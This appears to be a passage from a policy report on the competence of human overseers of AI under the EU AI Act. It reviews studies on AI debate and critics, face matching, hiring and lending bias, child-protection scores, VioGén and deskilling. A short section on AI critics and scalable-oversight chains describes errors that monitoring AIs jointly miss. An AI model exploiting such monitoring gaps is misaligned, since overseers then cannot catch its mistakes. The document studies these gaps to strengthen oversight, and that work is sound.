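*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Members of the public judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and those who heard two AI systems argue were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard one. Both topics are publicly contested, and a layperson can follow much of the evidence once someone explains it.

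Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from the simple methods they tested. Showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, which raised *h*, the share of errors corrected in the earlier error-rate model. But people must have lost roughly as much accuracy by doubting correct answers. Experiments in which half of the advice is wrong understate this loss, which would be greater with a deployed system that is right 95% of the time.

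### AI critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic, an AI system that looks for mistakes in another system's output, to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human programmers 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than the programmers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

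Programmers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Most of the detections came from the critic, and the programmers mainly judged which were real. Judging them takes programming skill, so the experiment supports giving critics to experts but doesn't show that laypeople could use them equally well. The same limit applies to the traffic-light ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, because all the participants were doctors.

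### Whether AI help counts as "necessary support"

A deployer could argue that a debate or a critic is part of the "necessary support" in Article 26(2), and that an overseer with such support needs less domain expertise. The first claim is quite strong, because Article 14 already provides for overseers to use interpretation tools, and a critic that helps a radiologist find more missed cancers would naturally count as support.

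The second half is weaker. Article 26(2) requires competence "as well as" support, so more of one does not automatically excuse a lack of the other. Under the task reading, a tool can still lower the necessary competence, provided it turns the overseer's question into one they can answer. Suppose a hiring system ranks an applicant low for lacking a forklift licence, and a critic points to the line in the CV that mentions the licence. An overseer who has never worked in a warehouse can read that line. But if the critic circles a patch on the mammogram, the administrator has two conflicting opinions and still can't tell whether the patch is a tumour.

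The administrator could just follow the critic. In the earlier screening example, 6 of the 8,952 benign labels were wrong. Suppose the critic objects to 4 of those 6 and to 2% of the correct labels. That makes 183 objections, of which 4 are justified. An administrator who reversed all 183 labels would recall about 45 healthy women for each cancer found, fewer than the 75 or so for the hypothetical expert who worked without a critic. So patients might be better off if the administrator relied on a second AI.

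But that would be a poor reason to call the administrator competent, because a person who always agrees with the critic contributes nothing the provider couldn't build into the software. Once the critic is part of the system, the errors left for human oversight are the two cancers that both AIs missed, and the administrator has no way to find them.

Those shared misses could be common. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its critic misses 30% of the errors, 3% of all outputs are wrong and draw no objection. If the critic learned from similar data and misses 80% of the errors, the figure is 8%. The overseer sees no objection to these outputs in either case. Adding more AI systems may not solve this. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled chains in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one. For a gap in ability at which the stronger side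 would be expected to win about ten contests out of eleven, they estimated that even the best chain would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and 10% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code.

A hospital could get most of the benefit by sending the critic's objections to a radiologist, who would review 183 scans instead of 8,952. The radiologist could also check a random sample of the rest for errors that both AIs missed. The hospital would then need far fewer hours of expert review, but the reviewer would still have to be able to read a mammogram.

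## Tests of working professionals: face matching, hiring and lending

A deployer that wants an overseer with domain expertise will usually choose someone who already does the job, such as a recruiter for a hiring system or a loan officer for a credit-scoring system. Researchers have tested whether people in such jobs have the skills oversight requires. The clearest results come from face matching, where the AI Act also gives overseers an unusually specific task.

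Article 14(5), in the European Commission's current text, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where many people who match faces for a living work. The exception lifts only the two-person rule, so a police force that relies on it must still assign competent overseers under Article 26(2).

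How much protection two people provide depends on how good each of them is. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested Australian passport officers, who compared ID photos with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reports that they also rejected 6% of the genuine ones. If two such officers both had to accept a photo and their mistakes were unrelated, they would accept only about 2% of the false photos but reject about 12% of the genuine ones. In practice, a close lookalike may well fool both officers, so the second would catch fewer false matches than this.

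### Choosing from a list of similar faces

Face-recognition software often gives its user a list of likely matches. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people choose from such lists. The task simulated a check for people who apply for a second passport under a false name.

For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photo of the same applicant, taken on average six to ten years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that nobody matched, and each judged 180 lists.

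| Group | Number of people | Average time at the passport office | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 8.2 years | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 years | 69.1% | 30.9% |

The passport officers used this kind of software at work and checked about 60 lists a day, yet they did no better than untrained people. Answering "nobody matches" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than either group, but would have caught no fraud. Random answers would have scored about 28%, so the officers were not simply guessing.

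The examiners investigate suspicious cases that officers refer to them, and some give evidence in court. Only seven took part, so the true average for such staff could be from about 54% to 85%, but they were clearly better than the other two groups. Their advantage came from picking the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as the other groups to answer that nobody matched. That makes them better suited to confirming matches under Article 14(5), where the danger is acting against the wrong person, than to finding every fraudulent application.

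Time in the job did not predict accuracy among the officers or the examiners. The officers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. The test took about forty minutes and measured each person's accuracy to within roughly seven percentage points. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by their results on tests like this one. They also suggest adding known matches to the lists that staff check at work, much as the EDPS recommends planting errors.

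The software made the task harder because it searched such a large database that the wrong faces it returned closely resembled the applicant. In an earlier experiment with ten-face line-ups and photos taken minutes apart, people made mistakes only about 30% of the time. A more powerful search can therefore leave the overseer with more convincing lookalikes to rule out.

Officers may perform worse at work than in the test because real matches are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would therefore see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. People tend to overlook things they seldom encounter, and *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.

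### Courses in face comparison

Training in comparing faces is domain training, so it could in principle help overseers recognise errors as well as look for them. Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven such courses used by police, passport, border and intelligence agencies. Most lasted a day or less, and many organisations treat attendance as evidence of competence. All the courses taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, but only two mentioned how often people get this task wrong.

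The researchers then tested four of the courses. They measured participants' accuracy before and after each course and compared the change with that of people who had taken unrelated training or training already known not to work.

| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of about an hour | 60 students | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half a day with an instructor | 204 staff at an Australian government agency | No improvement on any of three tests |
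| Three days with an instructor | 32 UK police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests with good photos, none on realistic casework |

The half-day course produced the most worrying result. Its trainees had worked in face comparison for seven years on average, and 93% of them believed afterwards that the course had made them more accurate. An employer relying on trainees' feedback would have judged the course a success.

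The three-day course raised accuracy to 93% on a standard test that uses clear studio photos. On the casework test, which paired photos such as police mugshots with blurry or pixelated images, its trainees scored 72% afterwards, compared with 71% for the untrained students in the comparison group. The course may have taught a method that works only when the photos show enough detail, but many of its trainees would have to work with CCTV footage.

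These results fit Article 26(2)'s distinction between competence and training, since hundreds of people completed the training without becoming more competent. They also suggest that a general AI course would help little, because it might persuade a verifier to spend longer comparing two faces but would not teach them what to look for.

Some newer training has done better. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) based their lesson on the features that help examiners most, which are the ears and facial marks such as scars, moles and freckles. Novices tend to undervalue these features. According to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, the lesson raised novices' accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage over them.

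That success may not carry over to other kinds of lesson. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* tested a five-and-a-half-minute module that helped novices compare fingerprints but not faces, so even closely related tasks can need different training. An agency would have to test each course on the task its own staff perform.

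### What examiners have that passport officers lack

Examiners spend much of their day comparing faces in detail, while passport officers do so as one of many checks on an application. Towler and colleagues add that examiners get more rigorous training, mentoring from senior colleagues and feedback on whether their decisions were right. An officer who lets an impostor through usually hears nothing more about it, so has little chance to learn from the mistake.

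Examiners also work slowly. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) found that examiners did no better than students when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. A deployer that hires an examiner but allows a few seconds per match would therefore lose most of what it is paying for. This illustrates why Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" as well as competence.

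Super-recognisers are people who match faces very well without training. Seven of them scored 76% on the candidate-list test, and the seven examiners scored 69%. This difference could be due to chance. Towler and colleagues then gave a larger group of super-recognisers an international proficiency test for forensic staff, with 20 difficult pairs of photos. On the scale below, guessing scores 50% and perfect judgment scores 100%.

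| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 106 novices, most of them police officers | 76.2% |
| 10 face-recognition systems | 87.6% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 16 forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 19 forensic laboratories | 97.4% |

The super-recognisers took about an hour, and the examiners took nearly nine. But the super-recognisers sometimes said with great confidence that two different people were the same person, which the examiners never did. The examiners also called nearly 10% of the pairs inconclusive, while the super-recognisers almost never did. An overseer's willingness to say "I can't tell" matters a lot to someone wrongly matched to a list of banned visitors.

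The laboratories' score supports requiring more than one verifier, because each laboratory gave a joint answer from a team of two to seven people. However, the teams had two months and could use their own software, and nobody recorded how they reached their answers, so some of the improvement may have come from better tools. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) also reports an advantage for examiners and professional teams when masks cover part of the face.

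It is still unclear how much of the examiners' skill comes from training rather than talent. The Australian passport office did not formally select its examiners, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* attributes the skill to rigorous training and experience rather than innate ability alone. It adds that some groups of less specialised staff also outperform the public, so not everyone in this line of work does as poorly as the Australian officers did.

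### The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals who make hiring and lending decisions would resist a discriminatory AI system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-stage experiment.

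The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how many to send back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

The researchers then trained AI models on the results. The "generic" models used the applicants' gender and nationality along with their age, education, income and interview score. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

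Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with a fair model or with a generic one. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did more sums or returned more points. Those with AI saw a grade for every applicant, and the researchers told them in advance whether their model used gender and nationality. They also warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

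Even when the AI most strongly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

The professionals also rated the two systems as about equally fair, according to the fuller account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). On a four-point scale, recruiters rated the fair system only 0.14 points higher and bankers only 0.03 points higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. The professionals had a warning about the specific system they were using, which is more than a general AI course would provide, but the warning made no measurable difference to how much they relied on the system.

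A much vaguer warning did help in Vicente and Matute's cell-counting experiments, but people there could look again and see the right answer. A professional who looks again at two applicants sees the same six characteristics and still has to decide which characteristics should count. The professionals also paid little attention to either system, which left less room for a difference.

The next table shows how well the chosen applicants performed.

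| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points returned per 100 lent, bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points returned per 100 lent, AI's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums, recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, AI's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Only about 4% had less than a year's experience in their field, and 44% had more than five years. The result is weak evidence of how well they do their real jobs, because working in a bank or a personnel department doesn't teach people to predict how well a stranger does arithmetic from their age and income. The AI's lead may also be inflated, because the researchers did not hold out separate data for a final test of the models.

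Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time and were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall effect of the generic AI as discrimination against women, but the detailed results in the 2025 report are less clear-cut. Among male professionals, the generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men, but its effect on female professionals was weaker. The evidence that it disadvantaged Italians is more consistent.

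The researchers afterwards interviewed 13 of the professionals, who had volunteered and can't represent all 1,411 people in the study. Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. Several said they would follow company policy even if it favoured certain groups, and one said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and personal qualities. They wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Understandably, they also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, because the experiment never told them what a justified override would look like.

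### Whether the professionals ignored the AI

The Centre's public accounts of the experiment seem to disagree. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences. The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, and that human oversight might perpetuate discrimination.

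Both accounts fit the same data. The 2024 account describes how little the professionals relied on AI, and the 2025 account compares their reliance on the two systems, which was equally low.

A system that people mostly ignore can still change the overall result. If an applicant with a strong recommendation wins 55% of the time and the other applicant wins 45%, the ten-point gap is about as large as the professionals' original preference for women, which was 54% to 46%. Each recruiter might feel quite independent of the software, but the company could still hire noticeably more of the applicants the software recommends.

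The experiment is therefore poor evidence of automation bias in the usual sense. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take advice from AI. But reluctance is useful in an overseer only if it is stronger for bad advice than for good. These professionals discounted both alike, as one would expect of people who can't tell them apart.

### Why fairness is harder to oversee than face matching

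Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so researchers can score every answer, find out who is good at face matching and check whether training helps. A passport office can do the same with its own staff.

A single hiring decision has no such answer key. Choosing a man over a woman may be fair or unfair, depending on the reasons, and discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across many decisions. A company would need about 1,100 of a recruiter's choices between comparable men and women to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for women as large as the one found among professionals in the experiment. Each of those professionals made 12 choices. A company could collect enough decisions across a whole department, but these would show the department's overall preference rather than any one recruiter's.

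To build the fair system, Gaudeul and colleagues first used software designed to correct bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. They removed both characteristics from the data instead. Experts at one of the project's workshops questioned whether this guarantees fairness, because other characteristics can stand in for the missing ones. For example, if women in the data earn less than men, a system that rewards high incomes will still tend to favour men.

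Overseers who check a hiring system for discrimination need knowledge that a career in recruitment may not provide. They need to know what the law forbids, which characteristics can act as substitutes for gender or nationality, and how to read results broken down by group. Only 17% of the professionals rated gender as irrelevant when choosing among applicants, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Lack of knowledge is only one possible explanation. Some may have put loyalty to their employer first, and the experiment paid them for picking productive or trustworthy applicants rather than for being fair.

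The experiment also had no comparison group from outside the two professions, so it can't show whether recruiters and bankers are better or worse at this than other people. A follow-up could include such a group, along with specialists in discrimination law and recruiters who had seen their own past decisions broken down by sex and nationality. If only the last two groups followed the fair system more than the discriminatory one, deployers would know what recruiters need besides experience before they become overseers.

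## Records from deployed systems

The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose between strangers in an artificial task. Records from systems in daily use show how staff handle real cases under a full workload, but they are harder to interpret because usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong. A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania is an exception, because a software fault made it possible to identify wrong outputs.

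### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses a family's administrative records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, or that someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool shows a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

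Some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros by mistake, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as one with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out which scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the screeners saw and did. They analysed 11,802 reports in which the screeners were free to decide.

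| What the screener saw | Cases | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | All others | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" flag | All flagged cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag | Flag was wrong | 57% |

When the displayed score was too low, the screeners often noticed that the family was at greater risk. They were worse at spotting false alarms, closing 43% of wrongly flagged cases compared with 34% of all flagged cases. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from closing more.

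Later home visits supported many of the screeners' decisions. After a screener sends a case for investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to offer services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody visited the families whose cases the screeners had closed, so any mistakes in those decisions stayed hidden.

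Screeners did not ignore the tool, though they could have produced much the same pattern by ignoring it and judging each family for themselves. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but its choice of families matched the scores more closely afterwards. Among families whose correct removal score was 18 or higher, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners investigated these families about equally often even when the displayed score was far too low, so the displayed score can't explain the whole rise. The tool's introduction may have led them to take the records more seriously.

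Besides the score, the screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the administrative records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and they ask whether screeners who start after the tool's introduction would do as well.

The study counts a score as wrong only when it differs from what the model would have produced with the right data, and most of the differences were small. It therefore can't show how often screeners caught scores that were calculated correctly but were badly wrong about a child. It also had no comparison group of people who knew about AI but not about child protection. Still, it is good evidence that experienced staff can catch plausible but wrong outputs in real work, at least when they have information that doesn't come from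 the system.

The screeners seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was faulty. An analyst could have found the false zeros by comparing the tool's inputs with the database, without knowing anything about child protection. Sánchez describes a similar problem with a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the model identified at-risk patients poorly, but routine use had not exposed the decline in its accuracy. The county's records therefore support having both domain experts and technical staff, as the Dutch authority suggests.

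### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres used a much simpler system between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person with the help of a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8 points. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

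The clerks could learn things that weren't in the software's data. One question covered the main obstacle to returning to work and had 22 fixed answers. Someone with a sick parent, no car and an old conviction could tell the clerk about all three, but the clerk had to choose one answer. The clerk could then change the profile if it didn't suit the person.

In practice, clerks had little ability to use that power. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a profile. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The way the software presented its results also made them hard to check against the individual case.

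In such an office, even an excellent clerk might rarely change a profile. Better training would have helped with part of the problem, but a well-trained clerk still could not have changed a profile if a manager had refused permission.

### Police ratings of domestic violence risk in Spain

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form about matters such as earlier assaults, weapons and jealousy. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases.

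This figure is weaker evidence that officers defer to the software than it appears, although it is often used that way. It comes from a 2014 study, and the police have changed the form several times since. More importantly, officers could raise a rating but never lower it. Suppose an officer thinks that 5 ratings in 100 are too low and 15 are too high. The officer can change only the 5 that are too low, so the records show 95% acceptance even though the officer disagrees with 20 ratings.

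The rule is the same under the current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. They may also fill in the form again, within 72 hours, before the file goes to court. An officer who finds a rating too low might therefore reconsider some answers instead of overriding the result, and the override rate would not show the disagreement.

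The software may also have been right in most of the cases where officers accepted its rating. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) finds that it identifies low-risk cases well, as very few of them lead to further attacks. It is weaker on high-risk cases, many of which are not followed by an attack, although police protection probably prevents some attacks. The ministry accepts many false alarms to leave fewer women without protection, which is also a sensible reason for letting officers change ratings in only one direction.

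Accepting a low risk rating sometimes had fatal consequences. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who went to the police in 2018 with recordings of her husband's threats, including "We will all end up dead and me in jail". The police issued a low-risk rating, and a judge relied partly on it when refusing to stop the father's visits. Seven months later he killed their two daughters. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police in Madrid accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

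An officer with more expertise in domestic violence might have raised the rating because of those recordings. But these cases are known because they ended in killings, and a list of them leaves out the many low ratings that were correct. A psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women who report violence is later killed. At that rate, an officer who assessed 200 women a year would meet such a case about once in 50 years, and so would learn very little from experience about recognising one.

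The ratings themselves may once have been a poor guide to the risk of homicide. A leaked document showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker (93%) had one of the two lowest ratings. According to Eticas, 94% of all active cases in 2015 also had one of those two ratings, so the women who died were about as likely to have a low rating as everyone else. Fifteen deaths are too few for a firm conclusion, and protection may have saved women with higher ratings. In 2019 the ministry added a separate calculation for the risk of homicide.

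Officers may also have lacked time and expertise. Eticas cites research suggesting that they relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload. Their expertise presumably did not fall then, so the change probably reflects a lack of time. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, had only 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children in 2017, fewer than one per station.

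The AI Act may not apply to VioGén. Martínez Garay argues that the version studied falls outside the Act's definition of AI because it does not learn or adapt after deployment. This is debatable, since the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt, not one that must. In any case, an officer who receives a plausible risk rating has the same job whether a learned model or a fixed formula produced it.

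### How to interpret a low override rate

The same override rate can come from different kinds of oversight. Each of the invented offices below handles 1,000 outputs with two possible answers, and its staff override 50 of them, or 5%.

| Office | Wrong outputs | What staff override | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, skilled staff | 50 | The 50 wrong outputs | 0 |
| Accurate system, staff who guess | 50 | 50 outputs at random | 95 |
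| Poor system, skilled staff with little time | 200 | 50 of the wrong outputs | 150 |

An inspector who saw only the 5% could not tell these offices apart. The staff in the last office are as skilled as those in the first, but they leave the most errors uncorrected because they have time to deal with only a quarter of them, so replacing them with better-trained people would achieve little.

Lack of time can also affect experts. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. IBM relied on oncologists to catch these mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. These doctors knew about cancer, so the competence they lacked was mainly knowledge of the system.

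Targets can have a similar effect. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices to people whose figures didn't match. According to the EDPS, many employees assigned to review the notices let them through without a proper check, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices. The same employees might have reviewed the notices carefully under managers who didn't set such targets.

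A deployer can separate these explanations by testing the same people in two conditions. It could plant known errors in an overseer's normal work, then give them similar cases with plenty of time and explicit permission to disagree. An overseer who misses the errors in both conditions probably lacks competence. If the overseer catches most of the errors in the second condition but few in normal work, the deployer should look at the workload, targets and managers. A regulator could then find that the deployer breached Article 26(2) by not giving the overseer enough authority or support, even if the overseer is competent.

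Where planting errors isn't practical, the comparison from Allegheny County is the best alternative. An employer could have an independent specialist decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, then check whether overseers overrode the system more often where the specialist disagreed with it. The specialist will sometimes be wrong too, but a large difference would suggest that the overseers can recognize the system's errors, and no difference would suggest that they were overriding it at random.

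### Loss of skill after AI is introduced

An overseer who was competent when the deployer chose them may later lose that competence. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the main measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

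A 2025 study of endoscopists in Poland, which Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors began using it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined. The natural explanation is that the doctors had become used to the software's marks and were worse at searching without them.

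The main objection is that other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the later patients may have been younger or healthier and so had fewer adenomas to find. Detection rates vary widely between groups of patients and doctors. In two trials that Sánchez describes, doctors without AI found adenomas in 40.4% and 20.3% of patients, so a modest change in who was examined could account for a difference of six points.

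Selection may also have affected the result, because once a clinic has AI, the examinations still done without it may not be typical. If doctors used the software for the patients who worried them most, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed. A busier schedule or new staff could also lower the rate. These influences could equally have hidden part of a larger loss, so the true loss may be smaller or larger than the measured one. Sánchez treats such studies as a source of hypotheses and concludes that they don't establish how large or lasting the loss is.

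Even if the fall in the detection rate was real, it doesn't by itself show that doctors lost skill. A doctor who expects the software to mark adenomas may search less carefully when it is off. That habit might disappear after a reminder or a week without AI, whereas a doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs practice.

A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how both groups perform without it. To detect a fall as large as the Polish one with 80% power, it would need about 825 examinations in each group, and more if some doctors are consistently better than others. Repeating the measurement a few months later would show whether the skill comes back.

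In the two trials, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. These gains are larger than the fall in the Polish study, so the fall doesn't mean that patients would be better off without the software. The danger arises when the software is unavailable or misses something, because an overseer then has to find what the software did not.

In the Polish study, the detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the trained radiologist in the earlier example, who corrected 63% of the software's wrong labels, became worse at recognising cancers by the same proportion, they would correct only about 50%. Nobody has shown that the loss would carry over to mammography, but such a loss would not change the radiologist's certificates.

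### Keeping an overseer competent

Article 26(2) does not mention renewing or retesting an overseer's competence. But oversight continues for as long as the system is in use, so it is more natural to read the article as requiring competence throughout the assignment than only at the start. On that reading, a hospital needs some way to notice when a radiologist's skill has declined, much as airlines test their pilots repeatedly.

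Practice without AI is the obvious remedy, but it can put patients at risk. Suppose a hospital switches the software off for one colonoscopy in ten, and the software normally raises detection by 14 percentage points. For every 1,000 patients, doctors would then miss adenomas in about 14 people that they would have found with the software. The hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations or old scans, where a mistake harms nobody, but it would need to test whether such practice preserves the skill.

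New staff are a harder problem because someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire the skills that others risk losing. The Allegheny screeners could fall back on what they had learned before the tool existed, and experienced radiologists can do the same. Years of service would eventually become a poor way for a hospital to choose overseers, because they would include years spent agreeing with the software. The hospital could instead require trainees to reach a set standard on cases without AI before they oversee any system.

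### What deployers teach their staff

*Helping citizens understand AI*, from the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, reports that the Commission's AI Office has collected more than 40 examples of AI literacy programmes from companies and public bodies through two surveys. This is more limited than good survey evidence on how many deployers train their overseers, for how long and in what. Employers can borrow ideas from the collection, but it can't show what is typical, because organisations that do no training have nothing to contribute. The programmes also concern AI literacy in general, so a long course for all staff may include nothing about the system a particular person oversees.

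The Spanish police protocol gives more detail on a single deployer. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad gives VioGén users a guide that explains how to interpret each risk indicator and fill in the forms. The Secretaría also tells the police forces to include the new protocol in their training, to keep officers' knowledge of risk assessment up to date. This instruction covers both the system and the field, which is well beyond a general course on algorithms.

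The strictest training rules are in the protocol's section on data protection. Everyone with access to the data must take the training, there must be evidence that they passed, and they must renew it periodically. The wording doesn't make fully clear whether these conditions also cover the training in risk assessment. If they don't, officers don't have to prove that they can recognise when a woman is in danger, even though they must repeatedly prove that they can handle her data properly.

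The protocol also assigns the first assessment to the officers who handle the initial investigation, while specialised officers carry out later ones. The first rating determines the woman's immediate protection, so an officer with less specialist knowledge may have to notice that it is too low. This problem would not show up in a survey that covered only whether a police force trains its staff. The survey would need to cover who makes each decision, what that person has learned about the system and about domestic violence, and how many wrong ratings they caught in their last test.
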